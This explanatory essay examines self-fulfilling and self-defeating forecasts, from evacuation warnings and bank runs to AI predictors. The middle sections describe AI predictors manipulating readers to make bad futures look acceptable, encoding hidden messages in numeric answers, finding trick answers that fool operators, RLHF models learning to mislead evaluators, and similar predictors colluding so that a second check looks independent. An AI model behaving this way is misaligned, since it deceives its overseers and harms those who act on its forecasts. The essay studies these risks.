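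People can often avoid the harm from an event without stopping the event, so some useful warnings still come true. Evacuating a coast saves lives but doesn't affect the hurricane. A forecaster can therefore give a 90 percent chance that the storm will arrive and still be right after everyone leaves. But if the forecaster had given a 90 percent chance that hundreds of people would die, the evacuation would have made that forecast wrong. The restriction to correct forecasts does the most harm when people can stop the predicted event itself, as with epidemics, wars and badly maintained dams.

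### What happens to the forecaster's reputation

A warning that people heed can look like a mistake afterwards. In his blog post *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that forecasters get less credit for a warning if people believed it and acted on it. A critic of his work had cited 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an exaggerated prediction of disaster. Tabarrok replies that one reason the disaster didn't happen was the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement to reduce the substances that damage the ozone layer.

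Tabarrok argues that this weakens the incentive to prevent disasters, because voters reward politicians for dealing with emergencies but not for avoiding them. He cites the UK's Covid inquiry, which found that the country had planned more for the effects of a disease than for stopping its spread. Levmore adds that political rewards may lead politicians to spend too little on precautions. If they are right, a government might do too little even when it believes and understands a forecast and has the means to act.

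Automatic retraining can cause a similar error. According to Fybish and Susnjak, models in self-defeating loops come to underestimate risk, and repeated retraining can make their predictions swing back and forth. If towns make all-or-nothing decisions, a retrained predictor's forecasts would alternate between 0.8 and 0.05, as in the rescue example. After each forecast of 0.05, 80 percent of the dams would fail. With the gradual response, the forecasts would settle near 0.177.

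Forecasters who know that their warnings will change what people do must decide whether to allow for that change. The essay on catastrophic risks describes this problem for climate scientists. If their forecasts allow for the measures society will take, they may reduce the worry that leads to those measures. If their forecasts leave the measures out, they will probably prove too gloomy. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, separates a *prediction*, which is what someone would bet will happen, from a *warning*, which is what they think will happen unless people act. He suggests that a prediction of disaster may move people more than a warning, which is easy to dismiss because everyone knows that somebody will act. He offers no data for this. To resolve the prophet's dilemma, Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting the outcome separately for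 each action that people might take.

### How people respond to real warnings

All four premises have to hold, and in practice each often fails for some people. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* draws on earlier research to list the steps between a warning and a response. People have to receive the message, understand it, believe it, identify the risk, see that it applies to them, and decide what to do.

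If 90 percent of people get through each of the six steps, only about 53 percent respond. Suppose volunteers repair the dam only if the forecast is 0.2 or more. Each volunteer lowers the risk by the same amount, from 0.8 if nobody helps to 0.05 if everybody does. With 53 percent helping, the risk falls to 0.40. A forecast of 0.40 is then correct, even though it describes a disaster that most people recognise and many are trying to prevent. More than 80 percent of the town would have to help for every forecast of 0.2 or more to be wrong.

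People who believe a warning may still not act on it. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* surveyed 362 people and found that 94 percent trusted cyclone warnings, compared with 54 percent during Cyclone Gorky in 1991. Yet 37 percent had not evacuated during the most recent severe cyclone. Some had good reason to stay, since 18 percent of participants lived in sturdy houses and chose not to leave. People may also stay when officials order them to leave. *Evacuation During Hurricane Sandy* (Brown, Parton and colleagues, 2016) reports that New York City ordered everyone in its Zone A to evacuate before the storm in 2012, but only a small proportion did.

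#### Disbelief

People may stop believing warnings after several false alarms. *Behavioral Fatigue* notes many reports of people who ignored evacuation orders for this reason, some of whom died. In interviews for *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, most participants said distrust of the first warning was an obstacle, which they attributed to earlier warnings of floods that never came.

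If the public mistakes a successful warning for a false alarm, fewer people may respond to the next one. Suppose a town repairs its dam, sees it hold, and concludes that the predictor exaggerates. If only a quarter of the town responds the next time, the correct forecast rises from 0.18 to 0.31. Each prevented disaster could then make the next one more likely, until a dam failed and people believed the warnings again.

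This loss of trust isn't inevitable. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that compliance falls most when people see alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, and cites evidence that forecasters can keep their credibility by being open about uncertainty. It adds that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano to be justified even though the expected eruption didn't follow. A predictor that publishes probabilities may therefore lose less trust than Jonah would have, if its readers understand them.

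#### Lack of power

People who believe a warning may be unable to follow it. *Disaster preparedness and response*, a US national survey, compared people who lack legal immigration status, or have a close relative without it, with everyone else. Among city residents, 79 percent of the first group and 47 percent of the second gave lack of money as a reason for disobeying evacuation orders, while 69 and 45 percent gave lack of a safe place to go. Participants in the flood interviews said they had no vehicles to move themselves or their livestock.

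A confident forecast of disaster can be correct when the people who read it are powerless to prevent the disaster. If the town had no money for repairs, the predictor could publish a probability of 0.8 and be right, even though everyone would recognise the danger. Whether a forecast defeats itself therefore depends on who reads it as well as on what it describes. It may stay correct if it reaches only the people at risk, but it would defeat itself if it reached a government that could pay for the repairs.

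#### Lack of time

A forecast can also arrive too late for anyone to act. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of Covid forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead, so that policy changes they couldn't foresee would have little effect on the numbers they were predicting. Short-range forecasts are more reliable partly because readers have little time to change the result. A predictor that is scored on accuracy and can choose when to publish might have a similar reason to hold back a warning until it is too late to help.

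Schubert thinks people usually underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster. He calls this *sleepwalk bias*, and his examples include warnings of environmental disasters and the Y2K computer problem. But he thinks people are more likely to let a disaster happen if it arrives too fast, is hard to see coming, or attracts less attention than more immediate concerns. The same is true if preventing it is harder than they thought, if they are in conflict (his example is the First World War), or if they leave the work to others (his example is climate change).

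Commenters on Schubert's post offered counterexamples, including the financial crisis of 2008. One pointed out that testing for the bias would require a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which would be hard to collect. His list is therefore a better guide than his general claim to which forecasts of disaster could stay correct. He includes advanced AI among possible examples of dangers that the relevant people might not see clearly in time.

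#### Wanting the outcome

Some readers may want the disaster that others fear. Schubert mentions Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution. Rulers could take this as a warning and make concessions, but revolutionaries could take it as encouragement. Whether such a forecast defeats itself depends on which readers have more influence over the outcome. If an AI system predicted a successful coup, the forecast might both alarm the public and embolden the plotters. If only the plotters saw it, it could help them succeed.

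A published forecast of an outcome that everyone dreads can also come true if each person's best response to the forecast helps cause that outcome, as in a bank run.

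## Why looking good is not being good, and how this rewards manipulation

When readers prevent every disaster they recognise, a confident forecast stays correct after publication only if the future it describes looks acceptable to them. Hubinger and colleagues describe this *selection effect* and also conclude that a predictor searching for such forecasts has an *incentive* to find "predictable futures that seem good to humans observing the prediction". The incentive requires more assumptions than the selection effect, and some objections to the argument affect only one of the two claims.

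### What the two claims need

The selection effect needs readers who act on forecasts and a process that discards the forecasts that turn out wrong. The predictor doesn't have to know that it has readers. For example, a newspaper could print forecasts that a program writes at random, and an archivist could later throw away the wrong ones. Readers will have prevented most of the disasters they recognised, so the archive will contain few confident forecasts of such disasters. It will still contain some forecasts of bad futures that readers mistook for acceptable ones, but their number will be limited by how often readers make that mistake.

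A predictor has an incentive to manipulate readers only if its choice of forecast depends on how they will react. It may work out their reaction in advance, or its training may have rewarded forecasts that happened to get a favourable reaction. The predictor must also have options, such as several futures that its answer could bring about or several ways of describing one of them. Finally, it needs a reason to favour a bad future, because readers will usually accept a good one when the forecast describes it plainly. Scoring rules can provide that reason because they reward predictable futures, whether good or bad.

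Suppose, using invented numbers, that a predictor's answer can bring about either a good future, with a probability of 80 percent, or a bad one, with a probability of 95 percent unless readers intervene. Forecasting the good future at its true probability gives an expected log score of −0.500. If the predictor describes the bad future plainly, readers intervene 95 percent of the time, so a confident forecast of it is nearly always wrong. But if a more attractive description reduces intervention to 5 percent, the bad future has a probability of about 90 percent, and forecasting it at that probability gives an expected score of −0.320. The predictor therefore scores higher by making the bad future sound attractive. It would choose the good future only if no description could bring the chance of intervention below about 16 percent.

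### One thousand futures

Suppose 1,000 futures would each follow from a forecast if readers let them happen, and 100 of them are good. Readers accept 90 percent of the good futures and 5 percent of the bad ones, or 90 good and 45 bad. A future picked at random from these 135 has a 67 percent chance of being good, compared with 10 percent if readers accepted everything. So the selection effect on its own helps, even though a third of the accepted futures are bad.

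Now suppose the predictor considers only the 100 most predictable futures, and just two are good. Readers who judge as well as before will accept 1.8 good futures and 4.9 bad ones on average, so the chance that an accepted future is good falls to 27 percent. If the predictor can also present bad futures so well that readers accept half of them, the chance falls to 3.5 percent.

| Futures the predictor considers | Share of bad futures that readers accept | Good futures accepted | Bad futures accepted | Chance that an accepted future is good |
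|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| All 1,000 | 50% | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| The 100 most predictable | 5% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |
| The 100 most predictable | 50% | 1.8 | 49 | 3.5% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted future is good equal the odds before readers judge it, multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rate for good futures to the rate for bad ones. With all 1,000 futures, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 90/5 = 18, which gives odds of 2 to 1. Considering only the most predictable futures lowers the starting odds to 2 to 98. Better presentation lowers the ratio from 18 to 1.8. Because the rule multiplies the two numbers, a predictor that does both causes much more harm than a predictor that does only one.

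Even in the last row, readers' judgement helps a little, raising the share of good futures from 2 percent to 3.5 percent. The 2 percent is a pessimistic assumption about how often the most predictable futures are good. If they were good as often as other futures, the figure in the last row would be 17 percent.

A predictor might be able to raise the acceptance of bad futures from 5 to 50 percent by searching through possible descriptions, even if it isn't especially eloquent. Suppose it can describe each bad future in many ways, and each description has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past readers. With 14 descriptions to choose from, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. Readers would see only the one that the predictor publishes. In practice, the predictor would need to try more than 14, because the chances would not be independent. Readers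 who notice a danger in one description would probably notice it in similar ones.

### What a predictor can do by answering

When different predictions would each come true, the predictor's choice between them can matter more than the facts it is supposed to report. Stuart Armstrong, who has studied AI oracles, illustrates this with a perverse donor. The donor has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and is willing to give up to £2 million. Before handing over the cheque, the donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then writes a new cheque for £1 less than the prediction. Every prediction above zero is therefore £1 too high, so the only correct prediction is zero, which leaves the charity with nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to the maximum, the only correct prediction is £2 million.

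The original £1 million has no effect on either result, and neither does the size of the donor's change, whether £100 or a penny. If the donor could also fine the charity, the correct prediction in the first case would be the largest possible fine. Armstrong concludes that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad, because a prediction that stays correct need not be close to what would have happened without it.

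Armstrong doesn't expect to find such a donor, because large gifts usually come from settled plans that involve several people, and one forecast is unlikely to overturn them. He thinks real self-confirming predictions, such as those in politics, mostly occur where events could easily have gone either way. But he makes an exception for predictions that give people new ideas. Suppose a company worth £1 million makes £100,000 a year, and its owner asks an AI system to predict next year's profit. If the system predicts zero, the owner may assume it has foreseen a fatal problem and close the company, which makes the prediction correct. If it predicts £10 million, the owner may cancel all existing projects and put the money into one that could possibly earn that much. If the gamble succeeds, that prediction is correct too.

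#### Answers that carry a message

In a stranger version of the example, the system predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The owner splits the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, replaces each number with the corresponding letter of the alphabet, and gets SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly the predicted amount. Armstrong presents this as an exotic case, but it shows how much information an answer can contain. A probability rounded to the nearest percent has only 101 possible values, while a 14-digit sum of money has about 100 trillion, more than enough to encode any sequence of eight letters.

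Armstrong also ran simulations of predictors with few and many possible answers. In each of 10,000 rounds, a predictor gave a number between −5 and 5. The outcome depended partly on that number, and the predictor's penalty was the squared difference between its number and the outcome. Armstrong set the penalty to zero for answers very close to 2.5, to represent an answer that tricks the human operator or hacks the system.

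One predictor could give only the eleven whole numbers. It tried them all, then kept giving the one with the lowest average penalty. Over 1,000 runs, that was −2 about half the time and −3 the other half, and the predictor's average penalty was 1. Another predictor could choose from 101 answers in steps of 0.1. It found 2.5 during its trials and gave only that answer afterwards.

Ignoring its own influence and predicting the average of past outcomes kept a predictor from settling on the cheat, but its forecasts were still poor. In 69 percent of runs it settled on 4, a fixed point where outcomes varied so much that the average penalty was 16. In the rest, it got stuck at −5, with a penalty of 9.

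These results depend on where Armstrong put the cheat. If he had put it at 2, the predictor with eleven answers would have found it too. The example therefore doesn't measure how common such answers are. Still, the more answers a predictor can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them is harmful. If one answer in a thousand would trick the operator, a random set of 11 answers has about a 1 percent chance of including one. A set of 101 has about a 10 percent chance, and a set of 10,000 almost certainly includes one.

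#### Emphasis and omission

Longer answers also let a predictor choose what to emphasise and what to leave out. Suppose a government asks what a region will be like in twenty years. One true answer might begin with a large rise in average income and leave out that most people under 30 will have moved away. Another might focus on their departure and hardly mention income. Checking either answer sentence by sentence would reveal nothing false, but the government would be much more likely to act on the second. The sensor forecast for the failing dam was likewise correct but hid what readers needed to know.

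A question can also be about appearances without the reader noticing. Hubinger and colleagues discuss an example, from a report by Paul Christiano and others, in which a predictor forecasts what a security camera will show. If a thief is going to steal a diamond and put a screen showing the diamond still in place in front of the camera, the correct forecast is a picture of the diamond. Someone who chose plans by looking at predicted footage might choose one in which people merely look happy on camera. The forecast is a correct and complete answer to the question, but the reader mistakenly treats the footage as the thing that matters.

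### How well people judge distant futures

Hubinger and colleagues don't expect people to be particularly good at judging whether a far-future world is good or bad, because it is likely to be complex, confusing and very different from anything we currently understand. They don't measure this, and a direct test would take decades, so the closest available evidence comes from choices with quick results.

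Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a small language model to advise shoppers, using ratings from a larger model that played the customer. The simulated customer rated one version's advice straight after the conversation, and the other's after seeing a simulation of how the purchase had turned out. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the adviser about that feature and the price. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

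| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers kept the item | 64% | 23% |

The advisers received almost the same immediate ratings, although one was much worse. For that adviser, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they did. Liang and colleagues explain that a person who rates advice before seeing its results has to predict those results, and the advice influences that prediction. Someone who reads a forecast and decides whether to accept the future it describes is in much the same position.

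The comparison has limits. The shoppers learned the outcome within minutes, and the bad adviser could win approval with false claims, such as saying that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. A predictor scored on accuracy would lose points for a false forecast once the outcome was known. But a distant future is harder to judge in other ways. The shoppers knew exactly what they needed, whereas nobody has a complete list of requirements for a society fifty years from now. And if the people in that society were content because they had learned to want less, present-day readers might disagree about whether the forecast had described a good future.

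### Evidence that people approve wrong answers

If readers stop whatever they disapprove of, a confident forecast stays correct only if they approve of what it predicts. Developers who score a predictor on accuracy are then indirectly rewarding it for approval, so experiments with models trained for approval give some idea of how this could affect the predictor.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They used automatic stand-ins for human ratings as rewards, and did not instruct the models to mislead anyone. They then paid people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct, allowing three minutes for each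 question and ten for each program.

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent on one version of the question-answering task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent on another. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, argue more consistently for wrong answers, and make subtler errors of reasoning. Their programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote, even when they failed more thorough ones.

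These increases are much smaller than the tenfold one in the example of the thousand futures, but the evaluators made many more mistakes to begin with. If readers accepted 41 percent of bad futures and 90 percent of good ones, only about 4 percent of the accepted futures among the 100 most predictable would be good. If they accepted 65 percent of bad futures, just under 3 percent would be. So the evaluators' judgement was a weak filter even before the models learned to get past it. People with more time or expertise might do better.

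#### Persuasion in conversation

More recent studies used stronger models and instructed them to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 19,000 text conversations, most of them about political issues. AI systems changed people's stated agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, had prepared for about eight hours on average, and earned bonuses for persuading people.

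The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasiveness rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims correlated only weakly (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. A predictor that can support a forecast with pages of detail would therefore have a considerable advantage over one that can publish only a number.

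However, among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single persuasive forecast would probably not be enough to bring about a bad future that requires steady public support over many years. But a one-off decision that is hard to reverse, such as signing a contract or approving a dam, needs support only when it is made.

#### Whether experience teaches people to be careful

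People might learn to distrust an adviser that keeps misleading them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having students discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer in every group.

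When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they became more cautious. In the first experiment, the model with a perfect record persuaded them over 95 percent of the time in the final conversation. The model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded them 61 percent of the time, although the instructions had warned them that it might be wrong. Students could tell that this model made many errors, but they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations. Without feedback, experience did not protect people, who accepted the answer of a consistently wrong model 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a consistently right one.

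Feedback about accuracy could make things worse when forecasts are self-fulfilling, because a reader who sees one come true has more reason to trust the next. This differs from the case of a student who sees the right answer and finds out that the model was wrong.

Both persuasion studies show what models can do when told to persuade. Wen and colleagues show that misleading answers can also emerge from ordinary training that rewards approval. None of these experiments tested whether a predictor rewarded only for accuracy would learn to win its readers' approval because its forecasts would otherwise not come true.

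### Objections

#### Readers can ask follow-up questions

A government worried about what a prediction leaves out can ask whether young people will stay in the region, or what its citizens would most dislike about the predicted future. Honest answers would expose some bad futures that had looked acceptable, so looking good would become better evidence of being good. In the last row of the table, if such questions cut the share of bad futures that are accepted from 50 to 25 percent, the chance that an accepted future is good would rise from 3.5 to about 7 percent.

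But the answers come from the same predictor, and more questions give it more chances to influence readers. In the study by Liang and colleagues, shoppers could ask about the one feature they needed, and many still regretted their choice. Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people substantially more than a static hint that only stated the model's answer.

Follow-up questions can also weaken the incentive. If developers score each answer separately, a myopic predictor has no reason to protect an earlier forecast, and a false answer about young people leaving would just lower its score. This works only for questions that events will eventually settle, which excludes "Would we regret this?" unless someone later finds a way to decide the answer. An answer that prompts the government to act can still change its own outcome, so the incentive can reappear within a single follow-up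 question.

#### A second predictor can check the first

A second predictor could look for dangers that the first left out. If it caught 80 percent of the bad futures that readers would otherwise accept, readers would accept 10 percent of bad futures instead of 50 percent, and the chance in the last row of the table would rise to about 16 percent. This assumes that its blind spots differ from those of the readers and the first predictor.

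The second predictor would also need to look for harms in the predicted future, or for other forecasts that would have led to different outcomes. If it checks only whether the event will happen, it will confirm that the first predictor's self-fulfilling forecast is correct.

A second opinion of this kind does not remove the incentive if both predictors choose forecasts in similar ways. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a predictor could predict that a similarly trained system will reach nearly the same answer. It could then get its best score by giving a forecast that would be self-fulfilling for both of them, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

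If the two predictors disagreed, readers would still have to decide which one to believe. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, models persuaded students of true answers in 76 percent of final conversations and of false answers in 82 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each student heard from only one adviser, so the experiment doesn't show who would win a debate. But it gives little reason to assume that being true makes an answer more persuasive.

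#### An accurate predictor has no wish to deceive

The selection effect and the incentive to manipulate can both arise even if the predictor has no beliefs about its readers' welfare and no desire to mislead them. The program that writes random forecasts shows this for the selection effect. The incentive requires only that forecasts which make bad futures look acceptable score better than the alternatives, and that the predictor or its training selects forecasts by their scores. The models that Wen and colleagues trained became more misleading because misleading answers earned higher rewards, whether or not the models represented them as misleading.

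If this objection is limited to consequence-blind predictors, it is right that the incentive disappears, because such a predictor can't choose a description for its effect on readers. But the selection effect would remain if someone kept only the predictor's successful forecasts, or if developers kept retraining it on outcomes that its forecasts had influenced.

But even a predictor with very little knowledge of itself might not be consequence-blind. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that it could simply believe that its predictions always come true. If it then drafted a forecast of a bad future, it would need to explain plausibly why readers let that future happen, and it might revise the text to make the future sound appealing.

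#### Exact fixed points are hard to compute

Finding a forecast that stays exactly correct may require the predictor to simulate millions of readers and how they react to one another. This makes a deliberate search harder, which weakens the incentive. But nobody demands exact forecasts, and accepting approximate ones can give the predictor more freedom. In the perverse donor example, only one prediction is exactly right. If the charity tolerates an error of £1, every prediction from £0 to £2 million is good enough, so the predictor can choose almost any size of gift.

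A predictor can also use trial and error instead of calculating a fixed point. Armstrong's simulated predictor tried its 101 possible answers and repeated the one that worked best. Armstrong thinks that a system that has only ever made ordinary stock-market forecasts is unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one, but he worries more about gradual learning. People adjust their behaviour slightly even to ordinary forecasts, so a predictor can learn which forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling, favour those, and get better at influencing its readers over time.

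The selection effect does not depend on how difficult the calculation is, because readers do the filtering. They decide which futures to prevent, and they will not prevent a bad future that they fail to recognise, however the predictor arrived at it.

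## When predictions of bad outcomes come true because each person responds rationally

A forecast can look bad to everyone who reads it and still come true, if each reader does better by acting on it than by ignoring it. Hubinger and colleagues note this as an exception to the assumption, made so far, that people who recognise a disaster in a forecast will act to prevent it. In their example, a forecast says share prices will fall. Shareholders would all prefer prices to rise, but each of them is better off selling before the fall. In such cases a predictor can describe a bad outcome plainly and still be right.

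Bank runs show how this works more clearly than share prices do.

### A depositor's choice

Suppose a depositor has 100 in a bank and faces these payoffs (the numbers are invented):

| | No run | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the money in | 110 | 0 |
| Withdraw it | 100 | 60 |

The 60 is an average, because the bank pays people at the front of the queue in full and those at the back get nothing. If the chance of a run is q, leaving the money in is worth 110(1 − q) on average, and withdrawing it is worth 100(1 − q) + 60q. Withdrawing is better when q is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. At 10 percent, leaving the money in is worth 99 and withdrawing it is worth 96. At 20 percent, the values are 88 and 92.

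The threshold is low because someone who withdraws when there is no run loses only 10 in interest, while someone who stays during a run loses the 60 they could have had. The threshold is 10/(10 + 60).

If all the depositors face these payoffs and trust the newspaper, they all leave their money in the bank after a forecast of 13 percent and all withdraw it after a forecast of 15 percent. The response function jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Because it jumps upwards, there are two correct forecasts, 0 and 1, whereas in the dam example it jumped downwards and no forecast was correct. If depositors had different thresholds, the response function would be a smoother curve, like the one in the first bank example.

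An honest forecaster could also cause a bank run by accident. Suppose the chance of a run is 20 percent if nobody publishes a forecast. If the newspaper prints that figure, every depositor has a reason to withdraw and the run becomes certain.

After the run, the depositors have 60 each on average instead of 110. They may have known all along that they would be better off if everyone ignored the forecast. But a single depositor who stays during a run gives up 60 without saving the bank. The depositors could prevent the run only by acting together, so those who believe the forecast would withdraw even if they understood perfectly that their own withdrawals would ruin the bank.

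### Two stable outcomes for a healthy bank

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explained why even a healthy bank is vulnerable to runs. A bank lets depositors withdraw at any time, which is useful to people who don't know when they will need their savings. But it invests their money in loans that it can't quickly turn into cash without a loss, so it can't pay everyone at once.

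*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical version. One hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank invests in projects that double in value over two periods but return only the original dollar if stopped after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after one period, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. If only those 25 withdraw early, the bank stops $32 worth of projects to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, enough to pay the 75 who waited.

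A depositor who doesn't need the money early has to guess how many others will withdraw:

| Depositors who withdraw early | Projects the bank has to stop | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $64 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $76.80 | $1.16 |
| 75 | $96 | $0.32 |
| 79 or more | All of them | Nothing |

Waiting pays less than $1.28 if more than 56.25 percent withdraw. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which only the 25 withdraw and one in which everybody tries to. In the second, depositors get back $1 on average, but some get $1.28 and others nothing, which is worse for all of them than if they had invested in the projects themselves. The borrowers suffer too, because the bank calls in loans and interrupts productive work.

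Diamond and Dybvig say that almost anything depositors can all observe could set off a run, even if nothing is wrong with the bank itself. Their examples include a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots".

But a small scare is not enough to start a run. If depositors expect 27 percent to withdraw instead of 25, each is still better off waiting. Diamond concludes that a run starts only after something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was false, because they might expect other people to act on it. A widely read AI forecast could too. Depositors wouldn't have to trust the predictor themselves, as long as each thought that most of the others did.

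### Why a public forecast moves people more than private information

Published forecasts have an advantage over private information even when they are no more accurate. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who each choose a number and want it to be close both to an unknown true value and to the numbers other people choose. Each person sees one public signal that everyone shares and one private signal of their own. The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise signal is usually closer to the truth.

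Let a be the precision of the public signal, b the precision of the private ones, and r the weight people put on matching each other, between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, the weight each person gives the public signal is

a / (a + b(1 − r))

If the two signals are equally precise and people don't care about matching each other, this is one half. If r is 0.5, it rises to two-thirds.

Suppose a public forecast values a share at $10, a trader's own research values it at $40, and the trader's best estimate of the true value is $25. The other traders have also seen the forecast and give it a weight of two-thirds. The trader expects the others' private research to average $25, so they should settle on about $15. The trader chooses $20, halfway between $25 and $15, although this is below the trader's own estimate.

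Every trader in this example is rational, yet together they overreact to the forecast and magnify any error in it. Morris and Shin add that private information becomes less valuable when people use it less, so they have less reason to pay for it. If investors stopped doing their own research because everyone was following the same AI system, fewer people would be able to notice its mistakes.

Publishing a prediction can still be better than silence. In Morris and Shin's model, publishing a signal leaves people further from the truth than saying nothing only if the signal's precision is less than (2r − 1) times that of their private signals. When r is 0.75, that means less than half as precise. A predictor that knows more than its readers therefore always improves their choices in this model.

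However, the model has only one equilibrium, while a bank run depends on there being two. Morris and Shin describe related research on games in which people choose between two actions, as depositors do. These games can have several equilibria if everyone knows the facts and knows that others know them, but only one if people rely mostly on accurate private signals. A trusted public forecast could therefore make a run possible where scattered private opinions would have ruled it out.

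The extra influence also depends on people wanting to do what others do. Morris and Shin find that when people want to do something different from others, like drivers choosing between two roads, they give public information less weight and private information more.

### Coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas

The depositors are in a *coordination game*, in which each does best to stay if the others stay and to withdraw if the others withdraw. Both outcomes are stable, and the forecast helps determine which one occurs.

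The situation changes if a rival bank offers new customers a bonus, so that withdrawing pays 115 instead of 100 when there is no run. Each depositor is now better off withdrawing whatever the others do, because they get 115 instead of 110 if there is no run, and 60 instead of 0 if there is one. But if everyone withdraws, they each get 60 instead of the 110 they would have had if everyone had stayed. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for everyone.

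In the prisoner's dilemma, a run happens even without a forecast. If the newspaper predicts the run, the prediction is correct but not self-fulfilling, because the response function is flat at 1, meaning that any other forecast would have led to the same run.

This difference affects how a predictor could help. In the coordination game, a trusted forecast of 5 percent would keep depositors calm and prove roughly right. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same forecast would be badly wrong, since people would withdraw anyway to collect the bonus. The two are easy to confuse because in both, people can say they withdrew only because they expected everyone else to. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether people would still have withdrawn if they had been sure the others wouldn't.

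### Does a predicted fall in share prices come true?

In the stock-market example, people ask a predictor what a stock's price will be in a year and use the answer to decide whether to buy or sell. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the predictor might forecast a decline, which would cause a sell-off that lowers the price.

But selling a share changes only who owns it. The company keeps its factories, customers and earnings, whereas a deposit withdrawal takes money out of the bank and may force it to call in loans.

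Suppose a share pays $5 a year indefinitely and investors want a return of 5 percent, so the share is worth $100. A trusted predictor forecasts a price of $80 in a year. Owners sell, and the price quickly drops to about $81. At $81, a buyer earns more than 6 percent a year from the payments alone. Patient investors would therefore buy, pushing the price back towards $100 well before the year was over.

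The forecast is right only if investors a year from now still won't pay more than $80. Since they want a 5 percent return and the share pays $5 a year, they must expect its price to fall to $79 the year after, then $77.95, and so on. The gap below $100 must grow by 5 percent every year, so the price would reach zero after about 33 years. Nobody would give away a share that still pays $5 a year, so these expectations are inconsistent.

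The advice to sell also stops being useful once the price has dropped from $100 to $81, because selling then no longer avoids the loss. Sometimes the price falls because the predictor has noticed a real problem with the company. In that case the forecast has informed investors, and the lower price is justified.

A forecast can cause a lasting fall in a share's price only if it does more than make investors pessimistic, for example by forcing some of them to sell. An investor who bought a $100 share with $70 of borrowed money may have agreed that the loan will never exceed 75 percent of the share's value. If the price drops below about $93, the investor has to repay some of the loan or sell. Such sales push the price down further and force other borrowers to sell. People who would normally buy at a low price may be short of cash for the same reason.

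Beliefs about other investors can also keep buyers away. A fund manager whose clients check results every three months might refuse to buy at $81 if other people's selling could push the price to $70 before it recovers. Both effects can hold a price down for days or months, but they are less likely to do so for a year, because borrowers eventually finish selling and some investors can wait.

Losing financing can do lasting damage by reducing what a company earns. Diamond and Dybvig describe a company that pays for long-term projects with short-term loans. If one lender expects the others to refuse to renew their loans, that lender may do best to refuse too, even though the company could have repaid everyone who renewed. Suppose a forecast sets this off, and the company has to abandon projects that would have brought in a fifth of its earnings. If the share then pays $4 a year instead of $5,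 it really is worth $80, and nobody can profit by correcting the price.

A forecast about the whole market could have a similar effect through investment. Morris and Shin quote the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 2001 that firms were starting to make investment decisions with the "hair-trigger behavior" of financial investors. If many firms cancelled new factories because of a predicted slump, their suppliers would lose orders and earnings would fall across the economy.

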